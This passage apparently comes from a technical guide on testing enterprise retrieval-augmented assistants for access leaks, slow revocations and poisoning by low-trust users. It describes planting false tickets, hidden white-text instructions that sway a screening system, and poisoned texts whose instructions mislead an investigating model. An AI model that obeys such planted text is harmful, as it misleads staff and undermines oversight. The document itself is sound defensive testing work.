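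Measuring only decisions to grant or refuse can also mislead. A classifier in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* made the right decision 89.7% of the time, but it granted 18.3% of the requests it should have refused and refused 5.5% of legitimate ones.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) set a pass mark for recall before testing. Filtering before ranking could lower recall in the top five results by at most five percentage points compared with the alternatives. Filtering before ranking passed all eight comparisons. It tied exactly with post-filtering, but the test had only eight distracting items, so post-filtering never ran out of candidates. A company should run the comparison on a collection of realistic size.

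### Timing a revocation

To measure revocation delay, the tester gives an account access to a planted document, asks a question to confirm that the account can retrieve it, and then withdraws access. The tester repeats the question every minute. The delay is the time from the withdrawal to the last prompt or cached answer that used the document.

The delay depends on how soon the index next refreshes, so the tester should run several trials, starting them at random times, and report both the typical delay and the longest.

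A tiered system needs separate tests for removing a person from a file's access list, changing the folder's permissions and removing someone from a group, because it may detect some of these changes and miss others. Azure AI Search, for example, detects changes to a file but not to the folder whose permissions the file inherits. The tests should also cover caches and memory.

To check that a deletion worked, the tester also has to inspect the stored index, because repeated questions won't reveal a chunk that is still stored but that searches no longer return. Liu and colleagues describe research on HNSW indexes in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in the index until someone rebuilt it, and an attacker with access to the stored vectors could still turn them back into text.

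### Writing from the lowest level

The same accounts can also test whether text from low-trust users affects the answers high-trust users get. For example, the tester files a ticket as a customer, claiming that the refund period is 90 days when it is 30, and then asks about refunds as the finance director. This test should run on a copy of the system, because false text in the live index could mislead real staff.

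The tester asks each question several times before and after planting the false text, since a model can answer the same question differently and may be wrong anyway. The rate of upward influence is

share of answers that adopt the false claim after planting − share that adopted it before.

Suppose the tester asks 200 questions once each, and the false claim appears in two answers before planting and 26 after. Subtracting the earlier share to exclude the model's ordinary mistakes gives a rate of 13% − 1% = 12%, though with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 17%. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly defines a poisoning attack's success rate as the share of attack queries that achieve the attacker's aim.

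The tester should also count refusals, answers that drop true evidence, and any actions the assistant takes. The test should cover every way a customer can affect what others see, including ratings and shared memory.

Some upward influence is desirable, so the tester should also file true tickets and count how often they improve the answer.

### What zero leaks can prove

If the true leak rate is p, the chance that n independent probes all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the leak rate:

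p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Probes, none leaking | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day at that rate, in 10,000 comparable queries |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | about 330 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Arceo and Narsing's 300 ordinary probes produced no leaks. The true leak rate may well be zero, but this result can't rule out 100 leaks a day. The upper bound on the rate is 1% for these probes and 3.3% for their 90 manipulative ones. A single leak in the 300 would raise the first bound to about 1.6%.

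Testing the whole matrix takes more probes, because thirteen forbidden cells and four routes make 52 combinations. If the company spreads 300 probes over them, each combination gets about six, and even if all six are clean, the upper bound on its leak rate is 39%. Running 300 probes on each combination takes 15,600 in total, which is practical when the test checks only chunk identifiers.

The same formula works for revocations. If 59 trials started at random times all finish within an hour, the company can be 95% confident that at most 5% of similar revocations take longer.

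The bound assumes that the probes are independent. If a tester writes ten questions and rewords each 30 times, and all versions of a question give the same result, the 300 probes provide only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is 26%.

It also assumes that the probes resemble the queries the system will receive. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked English requests to extract documents but let through 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. Testing only in English would have missed this weakness, however many probes were used.

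The inference is even weaker for attackers, because they don't choose questions at random. Hostile probes are still worth running, since each leak exposes a fault to fix, but a clean result can't show how often untried attacks would succeed. Of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey, 51 allowed the attacker a single query, and only 11 allowed several that could adapt to the system's replies. Most of the studies (61%) gave no adequate measure of uncertainty for their results, yet 92% reported that their defence worked.

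### What a verified rule adds

An exact authorisation filter gives a stronger guarantee than testing any sample of questions, because the wording of a question doesn't affect which documents the filter allows. The example company's rule has only 25 combinations of reader and document class, so a program can test them all.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* proves that its design keeps forbidden items out of prompts, and reports a test of 200,000 prompts that found none. Without access rules, 82% of 100,000 prompts contained forbidden items. For similar queries, the test alone would put an upper bound of 0.0015% on the share of prompts containing forbidden items. The proof also covers untested queries, as long as the code follows the design.

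To check that the tests could detect faulty code, the researchers also introduced 71 deliberate errors into an earlier version of the program, and the tests caught all of them. A company can run a similar check by switching off its filter in a test copy, where probes that still detect no leaks must be faulty.

A verified access rule doesn't protect a document with the wrong label, but a company can check labels by random sampling. If a reviewer checks 300 random chunks from the 50,000 labeled for staff and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%, or 500 chunks. Because a sample can miss those errors, the company should individually check any document that would do serious harm if mislabeled.

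### What to record for each answer

Tests can't anticipate every attack, so the company also needs a record that lets it investigate afterwards. For each answer, the log should contain:

- the time, the account, its trust level and the question;
- the version of the access policy and the reason for each decision;
- the identifier and version of every chunk, with its sensitivity and integrity labels at that moment;
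- the route each chunk took, whether search, graph, cache or memory;
- the model version, the answer and any actions taken.

Most of the access details match the minimum evidence that *AGL-1* recommends. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, also record the full prompt and each chunk's position in it, so that an investigator can rerun the prompt even after the source has changed. Eve, the saleswoman in the Copilot experiment, could delete her false report after it had misled Bob, and a log with only the report's identifier would then point to a missing file.

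If the company discovers that a ticket was false, it can search the log for the ticket's chunk identifier to find every answer whose prompt included it. If the system gives 10,000 answers a day and one in 1,000 included the ticket, the search will find 300 answers after a month. The company can tell the people who received them, then use its records of derived data to find the cached answers and memories that depend on the ticket.

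The log is one of the most sensitive collections in the company because it contains restricted text and shows who asked about what. Each entry should have the strictest sensitivity label of anything in it, and the assistant must never index the log. The retrieval service should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them. A small group of investigators can have read access, and a separate log should record what they open.

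Full prompts can go in a separate encrypted store with a shorter retention period. If the permanent log keeps a cryptographic hash of each prompt, an investigator can tell whether anyone has altered the stored copy, and the company can delete old text without invalidating the log.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

A chunk in the prompt may not have caused the answer. Cui and Liu test for this by removing text and running the prompt again. In their example, a system says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, although one of the three retrieved passages correctly names Canberra. Their program hides passages one at a time, finds the one whose removal changes the answer most, and repeats the process with its sentences and then with shorter phrases. It tests at most five passages and five sentences in a round, so it needs few model calls. A person still has to decide whether the text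 it finds is false. If a sentence is false, the company can remove it and keep the rest of the document.

An investigation that checks only the texts in the prompt can miss other poisoned texts. If an attacker planted ten texts and five reached the prompt, deleting those five lets the others take their places. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents RAGOrigin, a system that searches further down the ranking. It gives the model successive groups of five texts and stops once half of the groups tried fail to produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text on its similarity to the question, how well a model can predict the question from it, and how strongly it leads a model to the wrong answer. RAGOrigin divides the texts into two clusters by score and treats the higher-scoring one as poisoned.

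In tests of nine attacks on five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of poisoned ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from between 69% and 100% to at most 1%. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an earlier method, RAGForensics, which asks a language model which texts are poisoned. In the same tests, it worked almost as well against the five attacks that planted false answers. The four attacks that made the system refuse to answer still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the clean-up, because RAGForensics missed so many of their texts. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in the poisoned texts misled the investigating model. A company that uses a model to read its logs should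 expect the same problem and should not let that model delete or change anything.

RAGOrigin and RAGForensics start when a user reports a wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the reports are honest and that poisoning caused the error. A finance director who believes a false refund claim won't report it. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for poisoning without knowing the false answer in advance. They find keywords that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly influence the model, then check their effect again. They report strong detection on three question sets and six models. However, legitimate documents that agree with each other also repeat keywords, so a company should measure false alarms on its own files. It can also use the log to find answers that relied only on customers'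 text and have a person check a sample.

### What benchmarks and guidance leave out

Published benchmarks cover parts of this plan. The table compares three of them with guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks.

| Source | Forbidden access | Permitted access | Revocation delay | Upward influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klisura and colleagues | Scores refusals of database requests | Scores wrongful refusals | No | No |
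| *Role-Aware Language Models* | Scores requests wrongly granted | Scores requests wrongly denied | No | No |
| *MemArena*'s permission test | Scores secrets in answers | Scores useful answers | No | No |
| OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* | Recommends controls, but no test | No | No | Recommends checking sources, but no test |

Klisura and colleagues leave retrieval and longer conversations to future work. Poisoning benchmarks such as MemoryDojo measure the effect of planted text, but not whether it passes from a low trust level to a high one. A company therefore has to build its own matrix, which it would need anyway because its permissions differ from everyone else's.

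OWASP recommends vector stores that enforce permissions, separation between groups of users, classification of documents, and detailed logs that nobody can alter. In one of its examples of upward influence, a job applicant hides an instruction in white text on a white page, and the screening system recommends him. OWASP suggests detecting hidden text and validating documents before indexing them. These measures wouldn't stop a customer from making a plausible false claim in visible text.

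OWASP also advises accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, which isn't possible for a company whose support staff need to search customers' tickets. OWASP doesn't specify how many probes to run, how quickly a revocation should take effect, or how to measure what low-trust writers can change. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps vector and embedding weaknesses as a category and still ranks prompt injection first.
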